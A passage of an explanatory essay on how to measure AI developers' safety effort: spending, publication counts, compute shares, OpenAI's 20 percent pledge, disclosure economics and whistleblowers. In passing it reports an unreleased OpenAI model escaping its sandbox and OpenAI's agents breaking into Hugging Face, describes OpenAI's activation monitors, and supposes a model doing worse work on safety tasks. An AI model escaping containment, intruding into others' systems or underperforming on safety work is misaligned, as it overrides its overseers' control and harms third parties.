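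Tom's Hardware estimated Anthropic's costs for training, research and internal use at $5.93 billion or more for the first half of 2026. Applying the 6 percent safety share from Anthropic's sample week gives a rough estimate of $360 million for safety. However, the percentage and the total may not cover the same work, one week may not be typical of six months, and the result leaves out salaries. The estimate suggests that Anthropic spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety, but it cannot show whether that spending is rising.

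Companies do publish figures for pledges and grants. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI cited its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to health and to technical work on what it calls AI resilience, and in March 2026 it promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. OpenAI named resilience as a core focus but did not say how much of the money would go to it. It also listed a $2 million budget for grants to outside researchers studying AI and mental health. These sums do not measure what OpenAI spends on making its own models safe.

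Money may not be the best measure of how much these companies invest in safety. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to thezvi. Chips were scarcer, since the company said customers wanted more computing power than it had. If so, Anthropic could easily have afforded to hire more safety researchers, but would have found it harder to give them chips.

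### Counting published research

Publications are easier to count than dollars, and anyone can repeat the count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) compared everything on OpenAI's blog (59 posts since 2016), Anthropic's blog (86 posts since 2021) and Google DeepMind's list of publications (233 papers since 2023).

The author gave a language model, Google's Gemini Flash 3, only the title of each item. The model estimated the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the probability of safety to yes or no, so an item counted as safety research only if that probability was at least about one half. A title rated 45 percent safety, 30 percent capabilities and 25 percent other would not count, even though safety was the most likely topic. The author then fitted a trend made of straight segments for each company to estimate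 the probability that an item published at a given time was about safety.

The safety share rose at OpenAI and seemed to rise slightly at DeepMind. It fell at Anthropic, and the author called this "very robust" decline the biggest surprise in the data. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023. Someone who looked only at recent output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

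The author also gave an innocent explanation for the decline. Anthropic may do as much safety research as before, while the people who work on products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, publish more than they used to, which would lower the safety share.

Another likely explanation is that Anthropic's researchers increasingly posted on the company's separate website for alignment research instead of its main blog. Many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on that site, which the study did not include, so the measured share could fall even if the researchers were writing more about safety. OpenAI started its own alignment blog in December 2025, so anyone who repeats the study with the same sources may find a similar decline there. The fall at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that the company has lost interest in safety, even if the trend is statistically robust.

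The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover about ten years, or roughly six a year. If one more of a year's six posts were about safety, the share would rise by about 17 percentage points. The trend lines smooth out such jumps, but the uncertainty bands for different companies still overlap or nearly overlap.

Companies are also hard to compare because their publication habits differ. A company chooses what to show the public on its blog, whereas DeepMind's list includes ordinary research papers. OpenAI also seems to be choosier than Anthropic about what it posts. The author thought DeepMind's figure was probably the closest to how its researchers actually divide their time. But DeepMind also publishes a lot of work on scientific applications, which lowers its safety share without showing how much care it takes with its main Gemini models.

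Unpublished research matters even more. Developers usually withhold research that would help rivals build better models, but they have less reason to withhold safety research. A company can therefore appear to focus more on safety just because it publishes less of its capability research. Suppose a company completes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects in a year, and publishes 8 of the former and 12 of the latter. Safety makes up 10 percent of its projects but 40 percent of its publications. If the company completes the same number of each the next year and again publishes 8 safety projects, but only 4 capability projects, the safety share of its publications rises to 67 percent.

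The author thought the study's biggest fault was that it counts every item equally. An announcement written in an afternoon counts as much as an experiment that took a large team a year, and ten minor papers count for more than one that changes how the whole industry tests its models. The author suggested using preprints, the versions of papers that researchers post before peer review, instead of blog posts. Preprints would allow comparisons with companies that keep no tidy list of their research, and one could give more weight to papers with more authors. This method would still miss any work that companies don't make public.

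A count of papers can still reveal a very large difference. If a company publishes many papers on capabilities and almost none on safety, secrecy is unlikely to explain the gap, because safety results are usually less sensitive. Trends within one company are also informative if the count covers all its websites and its publication policy has stayed the same. Publication also has value in itself, because other developers cannot learn from safety research that a company keeps secret, even if that research protects the company's own customers.

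## The share of computing power that goes to safety

Staff counts, company accounts and lists of papers show little about how a developer divides its computing power among its teams. Several recent proposals for overseeing AI companies rely on that division instead, and Anthropic published a figure for its own in September 2026.

### Why compute became the favoured measure

Compute is scarce. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page summarises a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. A rich developer can still get more compute by outbidding other users, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. But in any given week, a developer has a fixed stock of chips to divide among its projects.

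Teams inside a company compete for its computing power. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its compute to a team working on how to control AI systems far more capable than today's. Fortune (2024) reported that executives turned down the team's requests for chips, and a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Counting the team's researchers would not have revealed the shortage, because they were still on the team.

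Developers also keep records of how they use their chips, since they have to schedule jobs and pay for them. OpenAI's records were detailed enough to show how its chip use changed after 7 August 2026, when early evidence suggested that its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities and the company moved it into more secure environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The rise made up for about 85 percent of the fall, which implies that the total shrank by about 2 percent. OpenAI interpreted this as showing that compute stays valuable and moves to other uses when new controls arrive. Restricting one model may therefore free hardly any chips for safety research.

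Dean and Larsen want companies to keep such records in a standard form. For each research job, a company would log the owner, the type of chip, the hours used, the code and datasets, and any further jobs it started. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by purpose. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its interest in the measure. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". This is more clearly true of total compute than of how it is divided between purposes. Contracts and electricity use can help an outsider estimate roughly how many chips a company runs, but they don't show what each job was for.

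### The formula and a worked example

The safety share is a simple fraction:

safety share = GPU-hours spent on safety work ÷ GPU-hours in a stated total

A GPU-hour is one specialised chip working for one hour. Chips differ greatly in speed, so companies have to convert the hours to a common unit, usually hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts a newer Nvidia chip, the GB200, as 2.53 H100s. If a safety team uses 100 hours on H100s and a capability team uses 100 hours on GB200s, the safety share is 50 percent in raw hours but 28 percent after conversion. Raw hours would therefore overstate the safety share of a company that gave its safety researchers the older chips.

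The share depends even more on which total is used and what counts as safety work. Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute uses 41 to serve customers, 4 for misuse filters and 50 for research, leaving 5 idle. Of the 50 research units, 3 go to work that improves only safety, 5 to mixed work and 42 to capability research.

| What counts as safety work | Stated total | Calculation | Safety share |
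|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-only research | All compute | 3 ÷ 100 | 3% |
| Safety-only research | Research compute | 3 ÷ 50 | 6% |
| Safety-only research and misuse filters | All compute | 7 ÷ 100 | 7% |
| Safety-only and mixed research | Research compute | 8 ÷ 50 | 16% |

The developer's conduct is the same in every row, but its press office could truthfully advertise a safety share of 16 percent while a critic put it at 3 percent, also truthfully.

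The choice of total also affects the trend. If the developer's sales double, customers might use 82 units and the filters 8, while research and idle chips stay as they were. The total is then 145 units, and safety-only research falls from 3 percent of all compute to 2.1 percent, although it uses as much compute as before. Measuring safety-only research as a share of research compute avoids this effect of sales, but that share can rise without any extra safety work. If the developer moves 20 units from capability research to customers, it rises from 6 percent to 10 percent.

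This second distortion could matter in practice because some proposals for slowing AI development encourage such a move. The Institute for Progress suggests that companies should have incentives to shift resources when automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, either to customers and new applications or to making further automation safer. Either shift would raise the safety share of research compute, but a shift to customers would add nothing to safety research.

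A single percentage also doesn't show where extra safety compute came from. The imaginary developer could add 5 units of safety research by serving its customers less or by cutting capability research, and safety-only research would be 8 percent of all compute either way. In Gan's model, taking the compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs the world's exposure to the dangers of each capability level and makes customers wait longer for better models.

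In the model's baseline, development at full speed would carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Safety research paid for by customers and concentrated early lowers that chance to 51 percent, and the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. If that is right, the amount and timing of safety compute matter more than its source. But the result depends on an assumed link between safety research and danger that nobody has measured.

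A developer could settle many of these arguments by publishing how many units of computing power went to each use, as verified compute allocation disclosures would require. Readers could then calculate whichever share they needed.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic published its figures on 17 September 2026. In the sample week of 13 to 20 July, about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* For research led by AI, the share was about 12 percent. Anthropic counts AI as leading a task when it completes most of the task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

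The two figures imply that AI-led research used at most about half of all research compute, provided that Anthropic counted it as part of the same total. If it had used half, the 12 percent of it that went to safety would account for the whole 6 percent, leaving no safety compute for research led by people. If it used a quarter, safety was about 4 percent of the rest. Anthropic's AI-led research apparently leaned more towards safety than its other research did. One possible reason is that large training runs, which count as capability work, use enormous amounts of compute and are led by people.

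Soni reports that Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. But work done mainly for safety presumably still counted as safety, even if it also improved the product. Dean and Larsen's stricter rule counts any work with a capability benefit as capability work, so Anthropic's share under that rule could be lower than 6 percent.

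Some press accounts misstated what the figures measured. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring". The figures were shares of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers, and they covered research such as interpretability, not just monitoring. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reported the 6 percent correctly but wrongly described the 12 percent as the share of research compute that went to AI-led research.

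The difference between research compute and total compute is fairly large. Tom's Hardware estimated that training, research and internal use made up about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute bill. If that estimate and the 6 percent figure define research in the same way, 6 percent of research compute would be about 4 percent of all compute.

One week is a small sample. The safety share would be lower if a large training run happened to start that week than if it finished just before. The week also came before Anthropic's staff transfers of August and November, so the share may have risen since. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down together. Still, the disclosure includes a date, a total and a rule for ties, which is more than the company has provided with any headcount.

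### OpenAI's percentages

OpenAI changed how it used compute in the summer of 2026, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training and shifting resources towards safety. In September, OpenAI said the shift amounted to 5 to 10 percent of its compute, according to MIT Technology Review.

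OpenAI's figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6 percent, because it measures a change in safety's share of compute and Anthropic's measures the share itself. If safety work used 2 percent of OpenAI's compute before the shift, it would use 7 to 12 percent afterwards, and if it used 15 percent before, it would use 20 to 25 percent. A developer that had kept safety at 15 percent for years would report a change of zero, and would look worse than one that had just gone from zero to 5 percent.

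The amount of compute moved to safety also depends on which total the percentage refers to. For the imaginary developer with 100 units, moving 5 percent of all compute to safety adds 5 units, while moving 5 percent of research compute adds 2.5. Compute moved "towards safety" could go to research, monitoring or tighter security, which a buyer or regulator might value quite differently.

In August, OpenAI published a third percentage, which is easy to misread. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, according to OpenAI, a new monitoring system for its riskiest work added about 20 percent to the compute needed for whatever it covered. The system uses detectors that need little compute to check a model's internal activity as it generates each token, then passes suspicious cases to more capable AI agents. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas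 de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that OpenAI was not devoting 20 percent of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment, although the article's headline suggests that AI companies devote 20 percent of their resources to it.

The share of all compute that monitoring uses depends on how much work it covers. If the imaginary developer monitored jobs that used 30 units, the monitoring would need another 6, but for jobs that used 5 units it would need only 1. OpenAI required the system for certain kinds of training and testing of its more capable models, and for all use of Astra. The extra compute it needed varied considerably between jobs. Nobody can convert the 20 percent into a safety share without knowing how much work the system covered.

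### Estimating total compute from outside

A percentage is more useful to someone who knows the developer's total computing power. Developers seldom publish that total in full, so Epoch AI estimates it from whatever they, their suppliers and their rivals have revealed. Its estimates cover the compute a developer uses for research, training and serving customers, whether the developer owns or rents the chips.

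| Developer | Estimate for end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Electrical power that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's part |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Electrical power as estimated by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's part |

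Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI on the company's statement that it was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts once its server and other equipment are included, so 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.3 million of them. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so the same power would run enough GB200s to match about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's mix of chips followed Nvidia's sales, with a delay for installation, which led to the estimate of 1.74 million H100 equivalents.

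The 1.9 gigawatts may cover cooling and the rest of the building as well as the computers, in which case OpenAI has fewer chips than estimated. As a check, Epoch AI made a separate estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 and the going price of chip time. This gave 1.64 million, close enough to suggest that the first estimate is not badly wrong.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The figure of 1.4 gigawatts for its capacity comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI has an interest in how they see its rival. That capacity would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending for the year was only about 42 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several explanations for the gap, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year.

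The computing power used by DeepMind and Meta's lab is even harder to estimate, because their parent companies also use AI chips for many other purposes. Epoch AI estimated that Google had 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation. Alphabet's finance chief had said that about half of the company's computing for machine learning served its cloud business. Epoch AI then guessed that DeepMind's work used 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent overall. It called its similar estimate for Meta "pretty rough".

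The ranges overlap too much to rank the four developers with confidence. It is also unclear what counts as a developer's compute, because cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own services. Including or excluding the chips behind those sales could change the estimates by 10 to 25 percent. A developer may be unable to move those chips to research, which is a reason to leave them out of the total when judging the developer's choices.

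These estimates do not show how much compute goes to safety. The closest figure they give is for research and development as a whole, which took about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, or the equivalent of around 900,000 H100s. One percent of that would be about 9,000 H100s, but only OpenAI knows what percentage went to safety.

### What the share leaves out

A developer that devotes a large share of its compute to safety can still use less for safety than a bigger developer that devotes a small share. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek had in total. Even if DeepSeek devoted all its compute to safety, that would be about an eighth of what OpenAI planned to use for that one project.

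Whether the share or the absolute amount of compute matters more depends on the problem. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about four and a half times during 2025. If safety's share stayed constant, its safety researchers' compute would have grown by the same factor. That is a large gain if they are working on a problem of fixed size, such as finding out why one existing model gives false answers. But compute for capability research would have grown just as fast, so if each new model brings new dangers, safety research may not have caught up at all. The share is therefore more useful for judging a developer's priorities, though the amount better indicates which experiments its researchers can run.

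Research also needs people. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the rate of progress in AI software as proportional to labour (including work by AI) to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling compute alone raises the rate of progress by about 37 percent, while doubling both inputs doubles it. The exponents describe research on AI software in general and may differ for safety research, but a safety team with plenty of chips and too few researchers will still soon run out of experiments worth running.

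Some valuable research needs little computing power. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute behind 36 improvements in training methods used in Meta's and DeepSeek's models, and concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. The same may well be true of safety research, where working out how a terrorist might misuse a model, or writing the principles a model should follow, takes mostly thought.

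Safety work that uses little compute barely affects a developer's compute share. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose rules for sorting a company's work and treat anything that uses little compute as negligible. This makes sense for their purpose of limiting the chips that go to capability research. But someone who used the same records to judge how much a developer cared about safety would overlook some of its most careful work.

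Slowing development or holding back a model for safety reasons doesn't count as safety compute. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pausing internal training, holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and requiring a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A delay of a few weeks could cost a developer more revenue than a year of safety experiments, yet it adds no GPU-hours to the safety total.

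Finally, chip-hours do not measure how good the work is. Suppose an AI model does part of a developer's research and completes 50 out of 100 capability tasks but only 40 out of 100 safety tasks of equal difficulty. If every attempt uses the same amount of compute, the developer needs 25 percent more compute to complete a given number of safety tasks than to complete the same number of capability tasks, yet all of it would count as safety compute in the developer's logs.

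Poor safety work by an AI model could therefore go unnoticed in a developer's safety share, and the possible error grows as AI does more of the research. Mint reports that Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work at Anthropic by August 2026. A developer could check whether a model does worse work on safety by giving it the same tasks twice, described once as safety research and once as capability research, and publish the result next to the share.

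## Why a developer's own figures mislead

Anthropic and OpenAI calculated their own percentages for safety compute, and no outsider has published a check of them. OpenAI had also promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research in July 2023, and more than three years later outsiders still cannot establish whether it kept the promise.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders, co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, gave themselves four years. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", which Leike said on Twitter was not a small amount, according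 to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Ten months later Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members. Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*). OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more between reviews could request "flex" compute. The team's regular budget was far below the promised level, and executives routinely refused its flex requests. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

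Five of the six sources said the shortage of chips got worse after November 2023, while the other said it went back to the team's beginning. That month, Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to get it chips. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told a Senate subcommittee under his own name that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

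Four employees said the team ended up with only 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*, which summarises a 2026 New Yorker investigation. The summary does not specify whether this was a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 or of the larger amount it had later.

In a July 2024 letter, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no. OpenAI replied that it was upholding the commitment, so it never had to give a percentage.

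The reply also changed the terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) described the promise as covering "safety-related research over multiple years". Altman went further, writing in a post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* that the 20 percent was for safety efforts across the entire company. OpenAI told the senators that it had never meant the compute for one team alone.

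The original announcement gives OpenAI some support. It first promises the compute to "this effort", straight after introducing the team, but later promises it to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment and says OpenAI expects many teams to contribute. Work on that problem elsewhere in the company could therefore count. But the announcement also describes the new team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of ChatGPT, on misuse and on bias. If all of that existing work counts towards the 20 percent, as Altman's version implies, OpenAI could have met much of its promise with work it was already doing.

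### Four missing terms

To check OpenAI's pledge, an outsider would need to know the total, the period, the recipient and who would verify it. OpenAI left the first three open to interpretation and did not mention the last.

"Secured to date" could mean the chips that OpenAI was running in July 2023 or also include chips it had ordered for later. The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a share of all the compute OpenAI would get in that time. The difference matters because OpenAI's compute grew quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 20,600 chips, which is 5 percent of the 2024 figure and 1.2 percent of the 2025 one.

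The timing was just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or a percent or two at first and most of it in the final year. The table shows what each version would mean in chip-years (one chip running for a year) if OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips.

| How the 20 percent is spread | Chips in the first year | Chip-years over four years |
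|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5 percent every year | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 percent for three years, then 17 percent | 1,000 | 20,000 |

If the promise allowed most of the compute to come at the end, a team that received 1 percent in its first year was on schedule. The four years run until July 2027, so on that interpretation OpenAI cannot have broken the promise yet. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI disbanding the team after ten months, but the wording allows it.

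OpenAI may even keep the promise without intending to. In September 2026 it said it had shifted 5 to 10 percent of its compute towards safety. If that means 5 to 10 percent of all its 1.7 million chips, the lower figure is 85,000 chips, and one year at that level would exceed the 80,000 chip-years of the most generous version in the table. But much of that compute may go to monitoring and security rather than research on superintelligence, and the shift comes more than two years after OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to use the compute.

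It also matters who was supposed to get the compute. Members of the Superalignment team knew which of their own requests the executives had refused, but they may not have known how much compute other teams were using on related problems. Their evidence is therefore strong if the promise was to the team and much weaker if it was to the whole company.

Finally, OpenAI did not appoint anyone to check whether it kept the promise. It presumably had the necessary records, since it set budgets every quarter. With only a slightly longer promise, OpenAI could have said that the Superalignment team would have at least 20,000 H100s, averaged over each quarter, from August 2023 to July 2027, and that a named accounting firm would inspect the logs and publish the result. The senators would then have needed only to read the firm's latest statement.

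### Claims that anyone can make

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. Suppose a careful developer puts 10 percent of its research compute into safety and a careless one puts in 2 percent. A hospital group wants to give a $50 million contract to the more careful developer. If both can announce any number, both will announce at least 10 percent. If the hospital group understands this, it will ignore the announcements and assume that each puts in 6 percent, the average, as it would have if neither had announced anything.

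Around the end of September 2026, executives from Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic met President Trump and signed a safety pledge. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that the pledge was voluntary and that Trump called it "morally binding". The blogger Zvi wrote in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety* that its terms included robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review, and he considered it real progress. It may be, if it leads the companies to do things they would not otherwise have done. But the pledge does not help distinguish the companies from each other, because Anthropic and xAI both signed it, and the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

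An unverified claim can still be informative if the speaker would suffer for lying, for example by losing the trust of people it deals with regularly. This deterrent is weaker for an AI developer, whose customers may never find out how it divided its chips between safety and other work. Actions that would be expensive for a careless company to imitate, such as holding back a finished model, are more convincing than statements.

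### When silence should count against a company

If outsiders can check whatever a company publishes, however, customers should assume the worst of a company that publishes nothing, and all but the worst companies will therefore publish. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed this in separate papers in 1981.

Three hypothetical developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, put 12, 6 and 1 percent of their research compute into safety. Customers know the three figures but not which developer each belongs to, and they prefer developers with higher figures. Each developer can publish its true figure or say nothing.

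If nobody publishes, customers assume that each developer is average, at about 6.3 percent. Ash's figure is much higher, so it publishes. Birch, at 6 percent, is slightly below average and at first prefers to stay silent. But once Ash has published, the average of the two silent companies is only 3.5 percent, so Birch does better by publishing too. Customers can then work out that Cedar's figure is 1 percent, whether or not it publishes. Economists call this process unravelling.

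AI developers have disclosed less than Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning predicts. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, no rule requires companies to disclose most of the relevant information about their internal AI research, so they disclose it in a limited way or not at all. When a Bloomberg columnist asked four developers how many safety staff they had, none gave a number. By Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, the developer with the most safety staff should have wanted to answer.

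The most obvious reason a developer's own figures mislead is that outsiders can't check them. A developer gains nothing by reporting its safety spending truthfully if a rival that spends less can claim the same figure.

Publishing can also harm a developer, and even modest harm can end up protecting the worst company. A breakdown of compute may give rivals hints about a developer's plans, and publishing a number invites criticism of it. Suppose that publishing damages a developer's business as much as a 3-point fall in its safety share would. Ash still publishes, because 12 minus 3 is 9, well above 6.3. But Birch stays silent, because publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 3 percent, while keeping quiet lets it pass for 3.5. Birch's silence benefits Cedar, because customers now think Cedar is probably much better than it is.

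Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning also depends on customers knowing that the company has a figure to publish. A developer may never have sorted its computing jobs by purpose, and so have no figure to hide. Cedar can pretend that this is true of it too, and customers can't tell that it's pretending, though an auditor could.

The developers in the example all use the same measure, but real developers can publish whichever one makes them look best. Ash might announce the share of its research compute that it spends on safety, Birch the number of its safety papers, and Cedar the size of its grants to universities. All three would have published something, and few customers would notice what each had left out.

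Finally, the audience has to want a high number. A hospital might, but some investors may see safety spending as money that could have gone into the next product. If Ash is about to raise money from those investors, it may prefer not to disclose its 12 percent. This is perhaps the hardest obstacle to remove, because better auditing would only make the figure more believable to the people who dislike it.

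### Goodhart's law

If these obstacles disappeared and customers began to reward developers with high safety shares, the figures would face a different problem, known as Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once the authorities rely on them for control. People now usually state the law more generally: a measure stops measuring well when it becomes a target.

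Anthropic's figure of 6 percent may be fairly trustworthy because so little depends on it. It isn't especially flattering, and Anthropic's rule for ties lowers it. If a large government contract required 10 percent, Anthropic's managers would be under pressure to raise the figure, and they could do so without making anything safer.

The easiest way for a developer to raise its safety figure is to relabel existing work. A developer that uses 3 of its 50 units of research compute for safety needs 2 more to reach a 10 percent target. It probably has far more than 2 units of work that serves both safety and other purposes, such as cleaning training data. By changing the recorded purpose of a few of these jobs, it can reach the target without changing how it uses its compute. OpenAI's 20 percent commitment changed from covering "superintelligence alignment" to covering safety efforts across the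 company. Whatever the motive, this had much the same effect, because it allowed more work to count towards the 20 percent.

A company can also raise its figures by doing more of the cheapest kind of safety work. If chip-hours are the target, it can run the same automated tests fifty times on chips that would otherwise be idle at night. If staff numbers are the target, it can hire junior people to label harmful content, and if papers are the target, it can split one good paper into four. Managers will prefer safety work that cannot delay a product, such as a test that everybody expects the model to pass.

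A target in chip-hours also discourages efficiency. The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost of its new monitoring system on to customers, so it has a good reason to make the system cheaper. But if its engineers halved the cost without causing the system to miss any more misbehaviour, OpenAI's safety share would fall. A company struggling to reach a target might therefore keep the expensive version.

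Lastly, a developer can choose a favourable week or total. Suppose safety research uses 3 units every week. All research uses 50 units in most weeks, but only 30 in the week after a big training run ends. The safety share is then 6 percent in most weeks and 10 percent in the quiet week, and a company that publishes figures for one week a year can pick the quiet one. There is no sign that Anthropic chose its week in July for this reason, but outsiders can't rule it out. Anthropic intends to publish its measures regularly, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Regular publication would help most if each figure covered a whole quarter or if an outsider picked the week.

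A developer can raise its safety share by leaving some capability research, such as early experiments that led nowhere, out of the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes that anyone measuring what an AI system took to build should count all the project's costs and compute upstream of the final system. The same rule would stop a developer from quietly shrinking the total, but not from relabelling capability research as safety research, which leaves the total unchanged.

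### What self-reported figures are good for

Developers' own figures are still useful, partly because developers can publish them quickly. Anthropic's figures for a week in July came out in mid-September. An outside body would first have to negotiate access and learn how the company's records work, and its findings could be out of date by the time they appeared because the industry changes from month to month.

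Developers can also provide detail that no outsider could estimate from sources such as LinkedIn profiles or electricity bills. The Indian Express reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic screened each of their actions beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 actions in a month.

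A developer can add up its own chip-hours and publish the total without showing anyone which experiments it ran. Any outsider who reads the underlying records might leak them, and a company that fears leaks may refuse to take part. Self-reported figures may be the only kind available soon for information that rivals would badly want.

The strongest argument for publishing a figure is that people inside the company can contradict it. When Leike left OpenAI, he complained that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Almost any research team could say the same, but his complaint became a national story and prompted a question from five senators because OpenAI had named a number. If it had promised only "substantial resources", Kahn's sources would have had much less to report. Although the pledge was vague, it made OpenAI easier to criticise than rivals that had promised nothing.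 OpenAI deserves credit for that, but it also gives other companies a reason not to follow its example.

A self-reported figure can also be a first step towards a verified one, since outside reviewers need a specific claim to start from. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor measures such as its compute allocation.

### Employees and penalties as safeguards

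If outsiders can't check a figure, employees are the people most likely to expose a false one. For much of OpenAI's history, they took a large risk by doing so. Kahn reports that departing staff had to sign agreements that let the company take back their shares if they criticised it or even acknowledged that the clause existed. His sources stayed anonymous for fear of losing their jobs, their shares or both. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. The company later told the senators it would enforce non-disparagement agreements only where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Senator Chuck Grassley also raised concerns that OpenAI's agreements might be discouraging employees from going to regulators.

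Current and former employees of AI companies, including Saunders, argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal activity. Promising a safety team 20 percent of the compute and giving it 2 percent, for example, may be scandalous but is not obviously illegal. The letter asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish them for going public if that failed.

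Safety staff are still in a precarious position. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees, named in press reports as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety or alignment, and two had helped investigate how the company's AI agents broke into the software firm Hugging Face. The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. OpenAI says it dismissed them for a serious breach of its rules on sensitive information and denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, according to its statement in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach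 Of Trust'* (2026).

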